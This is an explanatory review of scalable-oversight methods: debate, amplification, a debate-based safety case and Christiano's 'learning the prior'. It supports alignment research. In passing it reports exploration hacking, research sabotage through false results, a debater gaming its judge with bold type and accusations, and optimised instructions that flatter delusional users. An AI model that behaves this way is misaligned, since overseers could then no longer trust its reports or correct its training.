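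*Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for agents. It set up several defences using only 55 file-handling tasks, then tested them in eight other environments, including a database, a shop and a discussion site. Without a defence, between 41.0 and 63.4 per cent of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With a defence called MAGE, between 15.9 and 33.6 per cent still succeeded, and the paper's own method did better than MAGE in nearly all cases. Some safe behaviour therefore carries over to unfamiliar tools. However, the eight environments came from the same collection as the training tasks, so they may resemble those tasks more closely than the situations an agent meets in deployment do.

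### Testing on known answers

All of these experiments measure generalisation on questions or tasks that somebody knows how to score. The naive strategy needs a model to generalise to questions that nobody can score, and Bowkis and colleagues point out that researchers cannot measure this directly. For example, researchers may want an AI agent to design an experiment that reveals whether another model is honest. They could instead train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, but it would then learn how models behave in those tests, which helps only as far as the tests measure honesty.

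Some people expect that training models on more and more kinds of tasks that computers can check will eventually make them good at other tasks too. Models' skill at writing may not be evidence for this. Computers can't check whether writing is good, but people can judge it fairly well, so developers can train models on those judgements directly. Bowkis and colleagues think this training explains the skill better than generalisation from checkable tasks does.

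A perfect record on questions with known answers would not prove that a model handles unlabelled questions well. Suppose a developer leaves 40 kinds of question out of training, and the model handles all 40 well. If they were a random sample of the kinds it will meet, the zero-error bound would limit the share it handles badly to 7.5 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. But the developer could test only on questions with known answers, so the sample leaves out the questions nobody can label, and the results are evidence from one distribution about another.

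Such tests can still rule out some instrumental policies. If ordinary people provide the labels and experts know the right answers, a model that predicts ordinary people's answers will fail wherever the two groups disagree. Burns and colleagues did something similar when they scored GPT-4 against the correct answers to questions that its weak teacher often got wrong. But an honest model and a model that predicts what the best available experts would say will both pass every test those experts can write, because the two models differ only on questions that the experts get wrong.

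Leike thought developers should not depend on generalisation, because if they stop evaluating what a system does, they are "flying blind" and may not find out that generalisation has failed until it is too late. He accepted i.i.d. generalisation, from a random sample of judged tasks to other tasks in the same distribution, and wanted people to keep judging such samples after deployment. This works only if people can judge the sampled tasks, so he proposed giving them AI assistants for those too hard to judge alone.

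## Can AI assistance make people's labels good enough?

People who can't judge a long piece of work may still be able to judge any small part of it. Amplification and debate both use AI systems to break a question that is too hard for a labeller into smaller ones that a person can answer. If either works, people can label a sample of D* more accurately than they could alone.

Suppose a programmer has an hour to label a proposed 20,000-line change to a large program as correct or faulty.

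In amplification, she splits the question and gives the parts to AI helpers. She might ask what the change is meant to do, whether each of its eight components does its job, and whether the components work together. A helper can split its question again, until the questions are as small as "what does this function return for an empty list?" The helpers pass their answers back up, and she combines the ten she receives into a label. If every question is split into ten parts over four rounds, the label depends on 10,000 small answers.

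Developers build the helpers in stages. People first answer small questions unaided, and a model learns to imitate them. People then answer larger questions with that model's help, and a second model learns to imitate the combined work of person and model. Each repetition produces a model that does the work of a deeper tree.

In debate, one model defends the change and another attacks it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might go. The critic claims that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The defender traces the calculation step by step. The critic disputes one step, saying that the library it calls behaves differently. The defender cites the documentation, and the critic replies that the program uses another version of the library. The programmer then only has to check the version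 number.

A debate follows a single path through the tree of possible arguments. If the change has a fault and the critic can find it, the critic will lead the debate there and win. A critic's failure is therefore evidence that the whole change is sound, though it is weak evidence unless the critic is strong. Developers reward the winner of each debate over a long period of training, so that both models learn to find faults and to avoid claims they can't defend. A reward model can imitate most of the human verdicts, provided people keep judging new debates as the arguments change.

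The rules of the debate also matter. Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, told the interviewer Daniel Filan about trials in which people who knew physics argued in front of judges who did not. When the debaters could write freely, a debater with a flawed argument could avoid every attempt to focus on the flaw. Barnes and her colleagues therefore let debaters give up a small part of their score to choose which claim to examine next. A debater who knows where the error is will regain those points.

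Other debaters exploited ambiguity. In a problem about melting icebergs, one used "the iceberg" to mean only the ice in one step, and the ice plus an air bubble in another. With AI debaters, a judge can question a copy saved when the debater made the original statement. That copy has no record of the later debate, so its answer can't be based on which meaning turned out to be convenient.

### Helpers and the return of distribution shift

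The helpers are trained models too. The commenter jon crescent asked Christiano whether using them brought back the problem that labelling was meant to solve. If developers train a helper on D and use it to label D*, the labels depend on how the helper generalises from D to D*.

Christiano replied that developers should train separate helpers for D and D* or train one on both, but never train a helper on D and then run it on D*. In the programming example, people would answer small questions about a random sample of the new changes, and the helpers would learn from those answers. The helpers would then need only i.i.d. generalisation, as long as the same procedure produces the small questions in training and in deployment.

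This has several drawbacks. People have to start again with unaided answers about D* and build up through each stage. Each stage's questions also depend on the previous stage's helpers, so retraining a helper changes the questions that later helpers receive. As with DAgger, people have to keep labelling while the models change.

Helpers also have to be very reliable if a label depends on many of their answers. If developers check 3,000 random small answers and find no errors, the zero-error bound still allows an average of ten wrong answers in a tree with 10,000 questions. If a single wrong answer can spoil the label, the developers might want no more than one error per hundred trees, which would take about three million checks with no errors. They would need far fewer checks if the label stays correct despite a few wrong answers.

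Training on D* also doesn't give the helpers what a network learns from D. When jon crescent suggested letting them consult D directly, Christiano answered that the scheme would still have to specify how they use it, and that their method must be at least as useful as what ordinary machine learning does with the same data.

### A safety case built on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what developers would have to show before relying on this kind of training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send in a question, let the agent work for perhaps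 12 hours, receive something like a research paper, and reset the data centre.

The argument has four main claims:

1. Training has made the agent good at the debate game, so neither side could do much better by changing its strategy.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate within a set limit during deployment.
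4. The agent can't cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

The third claim deals with distribution shift. Debates assess the agent's answers and actions throughout deployment, and developers regularly retrain it on the results, so its training cases keep up with D*. Let v be the most that one decision can cost, k the number of steps between rounds of retraining, T the number of decisions, and ε the error rate that debate training leaves. Buhl and colleagues suggest that, compared with a system that always acts as intended, the total loss would grow no faster than

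v·k·√T + v·ε·T

The first term is the loss from adapting to new cases. If the agent makes a hundred times as many decisions, this term grows only tenfold, so its contribution per decision falls. The second term grows a hundredfold, because retraining on a flawed signal doesn't remove the flaw.

Both terms also depend on v, so the argument works only if no single decision can do much harm. The fourth claim is that sabotage would take more bad actions than the agent could get away with. If the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run and errs on 0.1 per cent of them, it makes about ten errors. Buhl and colleagues pessimistically assume that those ten do as much harm as possible, so developers would have to show that successful sabotage takes considerably more than ten. Resetting the data centre is meant to stop the agent from spreading a plan over several runs.

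Buhl and colleagues say that nobody could make this argument convincingly with current techniques. One obstacle is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training won't reinforce it. For example, a critic might never use an effective counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Developers would need evidence that the models aren't doing this, and there is no reliable method for getting it.

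The judges must also be free of large systematic errors. Researchers can measure judges' accuracy in mathematics, but this may not predict how well they judge questions without known answers. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more broadly, objecting that they mostly justify a system after developers have built it, while engineers in established safety-critical industries use them to reduce hazards throughout a system's life.

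### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

The second claim also assumes that a debater can find the flaw in a wrong argument. Barnes and her colleagues found that this assumption may fail for obfuscated arguments, which are wrong arguments whose flaws neither side can locate, even if both know that the flaws exist.

Suppose x is the product of two very large prime numbers, and a dishonest debater claims that x is prime. The debater divides the numbers below x into four ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor of x. A standard test quickly shows that x is not prime, so at least one of the four claims is false, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. The opponent has to guess which range to challenge, and the debater then divides that range into four more. If only one claim in four is false at each step, the opponent has about a one in a million chance of guessing correctly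 ten times in a row.

In this example, the opponent could present the test as proof. Barnes worried more about arguments in subjects such as physics, where a debater can make many confusing claims and no such test exists. She said that her team had not firmly established by experiment that debaters can do this reliably, but she was pessimistic.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate to keep debaters from gaining by obfuscation. A prover breaks the question into smaller claims. An estimator states how likely each claim is to be true, and doesn't have to find the flaw in the argument. The prover then chooses a claim, bets that the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low, and breaks it down in turn. This continues until the claims are small enough for a person to judge.

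If exactly one of four claims is false and neither side knows which, the estimator can give each a 75 per cent chance of being true. The prover doesn't know whether any given estimate is too high or too low, so it can't expect to win its bets. If the prover is honest and the estimator gives its claims too low a probability, the prover can follow the worst estimate from claim to subclaim until the estimator contradicts itself or a person checks the claim. The stakes rise each round, so the prover's final win outweighs any earlier losses.

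The proof that honesty pays requires the argument to be stable, which means that small doubts about the supporting claims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. In the definition, there is a constant ρ such that

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × highest chance that any one supporting answer is wrong

If a conclusion needs all four of its supporting claims, ρ is 4. If it has four true supporting claims and would survive the loss of any one of them, ρ is 2. For an argument with d levels, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results:

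- An honest prover that can answer all the smaller questions and break the problem down stably has an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does.
- For every prover, there is an estimator that limits its average reward to (the share of questions it answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η, where η can be as small as we like if the estimator uses enough computation.

With ρ = 2 and ten levels, the honest prover gets at least 1/2,048. A prover that is right on 70 per cent of questions gets at most 70 per cent of that, plus η. Training therefore favours correct answers, and detecting the difference takes on the order of a thousand debates. It would take about a million if the opponent had to guess where the flaw was.

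The second result doesn't require stability, so a dishonest prover gains nothing from an unstable argument. But an honest prover loses if it has only unstable arguments. This could rule out long mathematical proofs, in which every step is essential. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking those by computer. Scientific evidence may suit the method better. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, up to a sixth of all the studies could be flawed without changing the majority.

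The theorem shows that a good estimator exists, but not that training will find it. The proof constructs the estimator using the true answers, which nobody has. The bound on the estimator's size also contains the factor q·2^(3q)/η², where q is the number of claims in each step. With four claims and η equal to a tenth of the honest prover's reward, this factor is nearly seven trillion. A much smaller network may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't show that. The guarantee also holds only on average over questions, and it assumes that people judge the final claims correctly.

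An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem that came from the definition of stability. The team has since corrected it. Theorists are still working on the stability condition, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) studies it and proposes another protocol. Buhl and colleagues point out that prover-estimator debate also lacks Barnes's check on ambiguous terms, so a prover could use a word in different senses in different claims.

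### Experiments with judges

Experiments with people give mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people answered 41.3 per cent of the main questions correctly before seeing a debate and 57.6 per cent afterwards, so they were still wrong on 42 per cent. If debate made no difference, a change this large would occur by chance about 3 per cent of the time. On related subtopics, accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, but the statistical test gave no evidence that this was more than chance.

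The same experiment used AI judges. In one version, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent after a debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to about 79 per cent, though the fall could be due to chance. The two models began at almost the same accuracy, so a judge's accuracy before a debate doesn't show whether the debate will help.

Other studies compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge questions it. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges in several experiments were less accurate with a consultant than with two debaters when the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. Human judges often made mistakes because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. However, Buhl and colleagues note that debate has mostly helped when the debaters could see information that the judge couldn't,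 such as the text of a story. The gains had not carried over to settings where the judge had the same information but was less able to use it, which is closer to what labellers of D* would face.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests that setting more directly by having a weaker model label a stronger model's answers as right or wrong. The judge sees the problem and the answer. In the debate condition, it also sees a critic's argument, which improves its labels. The paper also cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games, in which debate had the highest success rate for a given difference in skill. But in all four games, success fell as the overseen system became stronger.

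Debaters can also cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI consultants work together to reduce their disagreement to a simpler point that the judge can check. This raised judges' accuracy by 12.9 per cent on average and by up to 27.5 per cent in some conditions. The method relies less on the judge seeing through persuasive arguments, but it needs the consultants to help find the point on which they disagree.

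Models trained with debate can learn to exploit the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used an AI judge and compared debates of different lengths. With a deliberately weakened judge, letting the first model rebut the critic raised accuracy nearly to the level the normal judge reached without a rebuttal. But the critic could easily sway the judge, and the first model learned to use its rebuttal to persuade the judge with bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic.

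### Combining evidence that shares a flaw

Even if people can judge every small claim, they still have to combine the answers. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing protocols have no good way to do this when the evidence is correlated, as in the earlier example of ten papers that depend on the same theory. Debate usually treats an argument as a deduction, in which the conclusion is right if every step is right. In a safety assessment, each part instead produces a probability.

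Prover-estimator debate can represent some of this, because the estimator gives joint probabilities for all the claims in a step. It could give a high probability to ten papers being either all right or all wrong. But the bound on its computation contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims in a step. For ten claims that factor is about a billion, and a real safety assessment might draw on hundreds of papers.

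Bowkis and colleagues also doubt that splitting a question always produces parts that people can judge. A safety assessment might include the question of how much we can learn about a large model from an experiment on a smaller one, and experts could disagree about that as much as about the original question. Splitting still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is the case in alignment research.

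### Knowledge spread across a dataset

Some knowledge doesn't come from a chain of reasoning. A network trained on the 50,000 finished building projects may have learned that a pattern in a contractor's invoices usually precedes a delay. If a debater uses this pattern to forecast that a new project will be late and its opponent disputes the forecast, the only justification may be that the pattern predicted delays in the past.

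In principle, a debate could check this quickly. The debater would state how well the pattern had worked in each half of the records, and the opponent would challenge the half where the figure was wrong. After 16 steps of this, they would reach a single record that a person could read. But Barnes points out that the debaters would have to know which half to challenge. A network stores the pattern but not how well it worked on each project, so the debaters would have to go back through the data whenever somebody disputed a pattern.

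Suppose developers want labels for 3,000 forecasts, each relying on a hundred patterns. Checking every pattern against 50,000 records means reading a record 15 billion times, whereas training a network with ten passes through the data means doing so 500,000 times. If D contains billions of records, checking even one pattern against all of them would take billions of readings.

Barnes concluded that debate could answer all these questions only if its tree included a subtree as large as the whole training dataset wherever such a claim might come up, which she considered a ridiculous amount of computation. Developers could refuse to use answers of this kind, which would make the system less capable than an ordinary network, or accept them unchecked, which would make it less safe. She preferred going through the dataset once and storing what can be learned from it in a form that people and their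 helpers could consult for every later question.

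## How does learning the prior let people do the generalising?

The central idea of Christiano's learning the prior is to go through the dataset once, as Barnes preferred. Developers look for background knowledge z, such as a few pages of forecasting rules and estimates, that people find plausible and that helps them predict the answers in D. People then use the best version, z*, to label a sample of D*. In the building projects example, z* might include the fact that railway projects usually finish late, and forecasters could use z* without reading any of the 50,000 records.

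The best version is the one with the highest score:

score(z) = log Prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

Prior(z) is the probability people give to z before they see D. P(y | x, z) is the probability they would give to the recorded answer y to question x if they assumed z was true. The sum runs over every case in D. Logarithms of probabilities are never above zero, so a score closer to zero is better. People only have to judge how plausible z is and what it implies for one question at a time.

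### The procedure

Even so, people couldn't do all of this themselves. Trying 1,000 versions of z on 50,000 projects would take 50 million predictions. Developers therefore train networks to imitate people's judgements:

1. People assume that some version of z is true and predict the answers to random questions from D. Developers train a network, f, on these predictions and run it on the other questions in D.
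2. People judge how plausible various versions of z are. Developers train a second network on these judgements and run it on other versions from the same search. If there are only a few versions, people can judge them all.
3. A search program uses the two networks to score versions of z on D, and developers keep the best one as z*.
4. People read z* and label a random sample of D*.
5. Developers train a final network on those labels and run it on the rest of D*.

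People generalise from D to D* by reading z* and applying it to new questions. Each network runs only on the kind of case it was trained on, so the final network needs only i.i.d. generalisation. Christiano's version trains f on questions from both D and D*, so that f can also give the final answers. In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, which explains a simplified version, Barnes keeps a separate network for D* but suggests it could share weights with the others.

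The first three steps have to run at the same time. As the search continues, it produces versions of z unlike the ones people have judged, so the two networks go out of date just as reward models do. People therefore have to keep judging new versions while developers retrain the networks. Christiano points out that f only has to be accurate for versions close to the current best one, so it may be only a little harder to train than a network that ignores z.

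The search may be difficult because a program can't improve a text in tiny numerical steps, as it can a network's weights. Barnes told Filan that people could show how they would revise a draft of z to make it more plausible or fit the data better. A network could then learn to propose similar revisions.

### Huskies on snow and on grass

Barnes illustrates the method with photographs of dogs. The labellers know what dogs are but can't tell the breeds apart, and they have no guidebook. D is a set of photographs with the breeds marked, and every husky in it stands on snow. In D*, some huskies stand on grass. Here z is a set of written instructions for recognising breeds.

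Suppose there are two versions of the instructions for huskies. One is a snow rule, "if the lower half of the picture is white, the dog is a husky". The other is a description, "a husky is a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog". People predict the labels in D equally well with either, and their log probabilities sum to −10 in both cases. They think the snow rule is very unlikely to be right, so they give it a prior of 0.001, and they give the description 0.2.

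| Version of z | Fit to D | Prior | Logarithm of prior | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White lower half | −10 | 0.001 | −6.91 | −16.91 |
| Large, fluffy, wolf-like dog | −10 | 0.2 | −1.61 | −11.61 |

The description wins by 5.3 points and becomes part of z*. A labeller using the description might give "husky" a probability of 90 per cent for a husky on grass, compared with 2 per cent under the snow rule. The final network learns from the labels people give using the description, so it should recognise huskies on grass. A network trained directly on D could have learned either rule. People can reject the snow rule even if they have never seen a husky, because they know that a dog's breed doesn't depend on where it is standing.

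The prior can't make up for a large difference in fit, because it favours the description by a fixed 5.3 points, while the sum over D grows with every photograph. The snow rule can fit better because snow is easy to see, while some huskies look much like other wolf-like dogs. If people give the right label 99 per cent probability with the snow rule and 98 per cent with the description, the snow rule gains about 0.01 points on each husky. It overtakes the description after about 520 huskies, if the two do equally well on other breeds.

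A better z could prevent this if the search finds it. It might combine the description with a note that the huskies in this collection were all on snow because the photographer visited them in winter. Labellers who know which collection a picture comes from could then use the snow as a clue in D and ignore it in D*. If this z fits D as well as the snow rule and people give it a prior of 0.02, it scores 3 points higher than the snow rule however many photographs there are.

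People can't be expected to come up with numbers like 0.001. Barnes would instead show them two versions of z, ask which is more plausible, and fit a scoring model to their choices. This could be enough, because the search needs only the difference between two scores. However, if every labeller prefers the description, their choices don't show whether it is 20 or 2,000 times as plausible as the snow rule. In the example above, the snow rule would score higher than the description after about 300 huskies if the ratio were 20, and after about 750 if it were 2,000.

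Barnes acknowledges that nobody needs this method for dogs. Developers could instead give the labellers a guidebook, or let them study D and take notes. The method is meant for data whose patterns are too complicated for people to learn from a few examples. It also assumes networks good enough to imitate people's judgements on cases like those in training. With weaker networks, the results would depend partly on how those networks generalise.

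### The Bayesian reading

The score comes from Bayes's rule, which gives the probability of z after seeing the data:

P(z | D) = P(D | z) · Prior(z) / P(D)

P(D) is the same for every z, so it doesn't affect which z is most probable. If the cases are independent given z, the logarithm of P(D | z) is the sum in the score. The z with the highest score is therefore the most probable one given D. The two husky rules fit D equally well, so the description is still 200 times as probable as the snow rule after we see the data.

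Someone who could read all of D and reason perfectly from the same prior would reach the same result. D is too large for anyone to read, so people make only the judgements they can, and computers add those judgements up.

Scientists have to judge which theories are reasonable, because science mostly supplies more data, and infinitely many theories fit any set of data. This is a reply to critics who might say that people are bad at judging how plausible even simple claims are, and that this is why we need science. If people decided, after careful thought, that a network's prior was better than their own, they could adopt it.

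It is less clear whether z* is a single hypothesis or a distribution over hypotheses. Read literally, the score picks out the single most probable hypothesis, called the maximum a posteriori estimate. Barnes told Filan that z* was meant to be a distribution. Christiano had also written that z represents a full posterior, giving the example that R₀, the number of people each infected person infects, lies between 2 and 3 with every value equally likely. But he also described z* as the set of assumptions, models and estimates that works best on past data. One later commentator could not see how the objective, as written, would produce anything but a single best hypothesis.

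The difference can matter a lot in a forecast. If each person infects 2.5 others, one case leads to about 9,500 new infections in the tenth round, compared with about 1,000 if each infects 2 and about 59,000 if each infects 3. The average over the range from 2 to 3 is about 15,900. Someone planning hospital beds from the single estimate of 2.5 would expect too few patients on average and would have no warning of the worst outcomes.

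A change to the score can accommodate distributions. Let q be the distribution over hypotheses h that z describes. Christiano's suggestion is to replace the prior term with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far q has moved from people's prior. One way to write the new score is

score(q) = Σ E_q[log P(y | x, h)] − KL(q ‖ prior)

where E_q is the average over the hypotheses in q. By a standard result, this score is highest when q is exactly the Bayesian posterior. Barnes likewise notes that using the KL divergence makes the method equivalent to a correct Bayesian update.

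The equivalence depends on whether we average before or after taking the logarithm. In Christiano's version, people's predictions already reflect the uncertainty in z, so the average comes first, which can give a different answer. For example, if half of the finished building projects were late, and the only hypotheses are "every project is late" and "no project is late", then both are false according to the records. But someone who treats them as equally likely will give each project a 50 per cent chance of being late, which fits the records quite well. The search could then keep a mixture of two false hypotheses. So this version only approximates Bayesian updating, though the approximation may be good when the data leave little uncertainty about which hypothesis is right.

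### Why the knowledge has to go into z

A reader of Christiano's proposal worried that f would make z unnecessary. A network usually has far more parameters than a short text has words, so f could store the facts about D in its weights and predict the answers without using z.

Christiano answered that training gives f no incentive to do this, because developers train it to predict what people would say and never fit it to the answers in D. Suppose that 70 per cent of the railway projects in D were late, but people with no background knowledge would put the chance of a delay at 30 per cent. A network trained on the records would learn to predict 70 per cent, but f learns to predict 30 per cent and would do worse in training if it predicted 70. Its prediction changes only when z contains the fact about railways, because people then change theirs.

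A z that contains this fact scores higher because it moves people's forecasts from 30 to 70 per cent, which adds about 0.34 points per railway project on average. If people thought the claim had only a one in a thousand chance of being true, including it would lower the score by about 6.9 points, and about 20 projects would make up for that. Clear evidence in D can therefore outweigh people's expectations, even when no individual labeller has seen enough records to change their mind.

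Another reader asked how the proposal differs from training a model to predict the future and explain its reasoning, with a penalty for explanations that sound suspicious. Under that alternative, nothing forces the explanation to match how the model reached its answer. A dog classifier that relies on snow could justify labelling each husky in D by citing its thick fur and wolf-like face. People would approve of these explanations, but the classifier would still fail on huskies photographed on grass.

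In learning the prior, people use z to make the predictions themselves. They don't see a model's answer, so a z that sounds sensible but doesn't help them predict gets a low score. If z contains the description of a husky, labellers apply that description to the photographs in D*, and the final network learns from their labels. If z is wrong, the mistakes it causes are ones that people make by following it.

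Developers can test z only on past data, so they have to rely on how well people do on D and how plausible they find z. If z works on D only by coincidence but people still find it plausible, as they might have found exponential growth in the subscription example, the labels for D* will be wrong.

### Experiments on parts of the method

Nobody appears to have published a test of the whole procedure. Barnes called it "more of a research proposal than an algorithm" and told Filan that she had no version in mind that seemed likely to work in practice. In June 2026, a reader of *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (Biddulph and colleagues, 2026) noticed that the paper's method resembled imitative generalisation but knew of no experiments on the proposal itself. But researchers have tested methods that share some of its parts.

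The closest work is *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (Ellis, 2023). In one task, people saw a few numbers from a hidden set and rated how likely other numbers were to belong to it. Given the same numbers, a language model proposed up to 100 hypotheses in English, such as "powers of two", and translated each into a short program that listed the matching numbers from 1 to 100.

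Ellis weighted each hypothesis by its prior and by how well it explained the examples. For instance, there are seven powers of two and 50 even numbers from 1 to 100. If the examples are random members of the hidden set, 16, 8, 2 and 64 are about 2,600 times as probable under "powers of two" as under "even numbers". The system averaged its predictions over all the weighted hypotheses instead of using a single best z.

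To make the prior resemble people's, Ellis adjusted it until the system's predictions matched their ratings, so nobody had to say how plausible a hypothesis was. Zhu and Griffiths, in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, also uncover priors without asking for them directly, by chaining successive inferences. Researchers had used this method on people before Zhu and Griffiths applied it to language models. Either approach might help where labellers can compare two versions of z but can't say how much more plausible one is.

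Ellis also used data from 1,596 people who had learned 112 concepts from examples of coloured shapes. With 100 hypotheses for each batch of shapes, the system explained 81 per cent of the variation in people's responses. Its accuracy was within 3 per cent of theirs and higher than GPT-4's alone. The fitted prior was critical to this result, because the original prior, from a language model, depended too much on a hypothesis's wording. With the fitted prior, the system also learned two new concepts. It learned "shapes with the majority colour" after two batches, as people did, and "shapes with the least common colour" after four, one more than people needed.

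The system also copied people's mistakes. In one case the right object had to be blue and the largest of all, but both people and the system seem to have looked for the largest blue object. When Ellis adjusted the prior for accuracy alone, the system did slightly better than people but matched their responses less well. So a prior closer to people's can be less accurate, at least on small puzzles with known answers.

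These experiments leave out two important parts of learning the prior. A program applied each hypothesis, so the experiments didn't test whether people can predict well from a z they are given. The new examples also came from the same kinds of puzzle as the old ones, so there was no shift like the one from snow to grass.

### Optimising instructions for a language model

Biddulph and colleagues searched for written instructions instead of changing a model's weights. They used GEPA, a program that works in a loop. A language model follows some instructions on many training examples, and a reward function scores its responses. Another language model reads the examples, responses and scores, and revises the instructions. GEPA keeps the versions that score best. The instructions serve as z, and the model that follows them takes the place of the people.

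The team deliberately used flawed reward functions. In one setting, the reward favoured agreeing with delusional users, but only if they had trusted AI advice in the past. GEPA produced instructions for recognising trusting users and confirming their suspicions. Across three settings, most instructions that led to frequent cheating described the cheating openly. Models that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning mentioned it less consistently in their written reasoning.

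The team then had a language model delete the instructions to cheat. The flawed reward fell, cheating became less common, and performance on what the team actually wanted improved. This supports the hope that readers can find and remove a bad rule when a system stores what it learns as text. But some of the remaining instructions still caused problems. One told the model to use words like "neurological" and "quantum", and it tended to make the model support users' delusions with pseudoscience, although it didn't mention delusions.

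Learning the prior would lower the score of an implausible rule during the search, whereas Biddulph and colleagues removed bad rules afterwards. Their model also had its own tendencies, so if it already cheated without being told to, the text GEPA produced did not need to describe the cheating. Christiano's f avoids this problem in principle, because it is trained to predict what people would do with z.

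A language model can also react to a text very differently from a person. In *GEPA* (2025), the same program searched for instructions that would make a model fail. It had to keep everything needed for the task but could add distractions such as trivia. The instructions it found cut GPT-5 Mini's success rate on competition mathematics problems from 76 to 10 per cent. A person might see nothing wrong with these instructions beyond the irrelevant facts. Developers who use a language model in place of people would therefore need to check that it uses z as people do.

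Other work shows that optimised instructions can hold knowledge learned from data. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), GEPA wrote rules for predicting outcomes from visible features of a task. With these rules, small models decided new cases successfully without requesting the information they would otherwise have needed. *Object Aligner* (2026) sets up a similar search. GEPA starts with instructions that specify only the output format and has to infer from scores how inputs relate to answers. Neither search checks whether people find the rules plausible.

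In two of the three settings that Biddulph and colleagues tested, no written instructions led to as much reward as reinforcement learning did. Giving GEPA examples from a model trained with reinforcement learning closed part of the gap. The team thinks better search methods could close more of it, but that some strategies may be hard to put into words.

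## Can the learned background knowledge match a neural network and still be judged by people?

Christiano expected written knowledge to have trouble competing with ordinary training, and he gave two reasons in *Learning the prior* (2020), the post that introduced his method.

Finding good background knowledge z may be much harder than fitting a network to the data D, because a program can't adjust text in tiny steps as it adjusts weights. Developers must also train f, the network that predicts what people would say given z, during the search, which may make the search harder still.

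The other reason is that even the best z might lead to mediocre forecasts. Someone who reads a few pages about building projects won't forecast as well as someone who has spent years with the 50,000 records, and a network may beat them both. Christiano wanted forecasts at least as good as the network's on new questions from D itself, where ordinary training works best.

He was fairly optimistic about the search, because he saw it as a concrete machine-learning problem. To get past the limits of human forecasting, he proposed letting z grow beyond what anyone could read. But people still have to judge it. In an interview for AXRP (2021), Filan's podcast, Barnes described the hard part as finding a form of z that developers can optimise about as easily as a large network and that people can still understand. She and Christiano have considered four forms:

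| Form of z | What it can hold | How developers search for it | How people check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few pages of text | Rules and estimates that fit into words | Revise drafts and keep the best | Read all of it |
| A library | Far more facts than one person can learn | Revise drafts, with much more text to cover | Read passages that AI helpers or debaters pick out |
| Text that a model writes on demand | More text than anyone could store | Adjust a short list of numbers that determines the text | Open one passage at a time, with the same help |
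| A network with notes | Potentially everything a network can learn | Train the weights and revise the notes together | Compare the notes with the network's structure |

### From a few pages to a library

Barnes points out in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* that explaining how to recognise a dog breed is probably much harder than teaching it with examples. People recognise animals without knowing which features they use. Developers could add diagrams to z, but diagrams help because people are already good at seeing. To show how much a text would have to explain without that ability, Barnes imagines a blind labeller who has to classify photographs from written instructions. The labeller would have to go through each image pixel by pixel, doing calculations to find edges and other simple features, before the instructions could refer to ears or tails.

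With protein folding, everyone is in the blind labeller's position, because AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, has learned patterns that people cannot naturally perceive. Barnes told Filan that putting everything AlphaFold has learned into text would make the search extremely inefficient, and that readers would not understand the text at all.

Christiano's larger z is a library of books containing facts and rules of thumb. Nobody has to read it all, because for each question two AI systems debate what to predict if everything in the library is true, and they quote the few sentences that matter. A forecaster judging whether a new railway station will open on time might see one paragraph about the contractor's earlier projects and another about how much weight to give them. This is slightly more demanding than using debate only to answer questions, because people must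 also use it to judge how plausible the library was before anyone saw D.

A written version of everything a network has learned could be many orders of magnitude longer than the network. Christiano therefore suggested having another model write it on demand. In the simplest version, the model receives a number i and returns the i-th word. He thought plain running text was unlikely to work, and preferred a tree in which each part splits into slightly simpler parts, until they are simple enough to read. If every part splits into ten others, a reader can reach any of a trillion passages in twelve steps, and the model only has to produce one step at a time.

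No search program could revise a trillion passages individually. Christiano proposed that people, with AI assistance, demonstrate how they would come up with possible libraries. A model would learn to imitate them, and a short list of numbers would determine which library it produced. The program could then adjust those numbers slightly and check whether the score improved. People could read the library produced by the best list, even though the list itself would be meaningless to them. This is practical only if learning to imitate people's exploration is easy compared with the rest of the training, and searching over the numbers is easier than searching over networks. Christiano found both plausible, at least in the simpler case where people explore short texts unaided.

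Some passages might not come up until deployment, when the model could write anything. Christiano answered that the debate about the library's plausibility should already have covered them. A debater who wants to show that the library is needlessly complicated has a reason to examine every passage, at least somewhere in the tree of possible arguments. This protects against a bad passage only if the debater can find it and explain what is wrong with it.

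### Why z may end up resembling the network

Jon crescent noticed that the proposal seems to assume that D can be greatly compressed without losing its main lessons. If D records the movements of the planets, for example, z might be the laws of physics. But the records of building projects may have no such laws behind them, only thousands of weak patterns.

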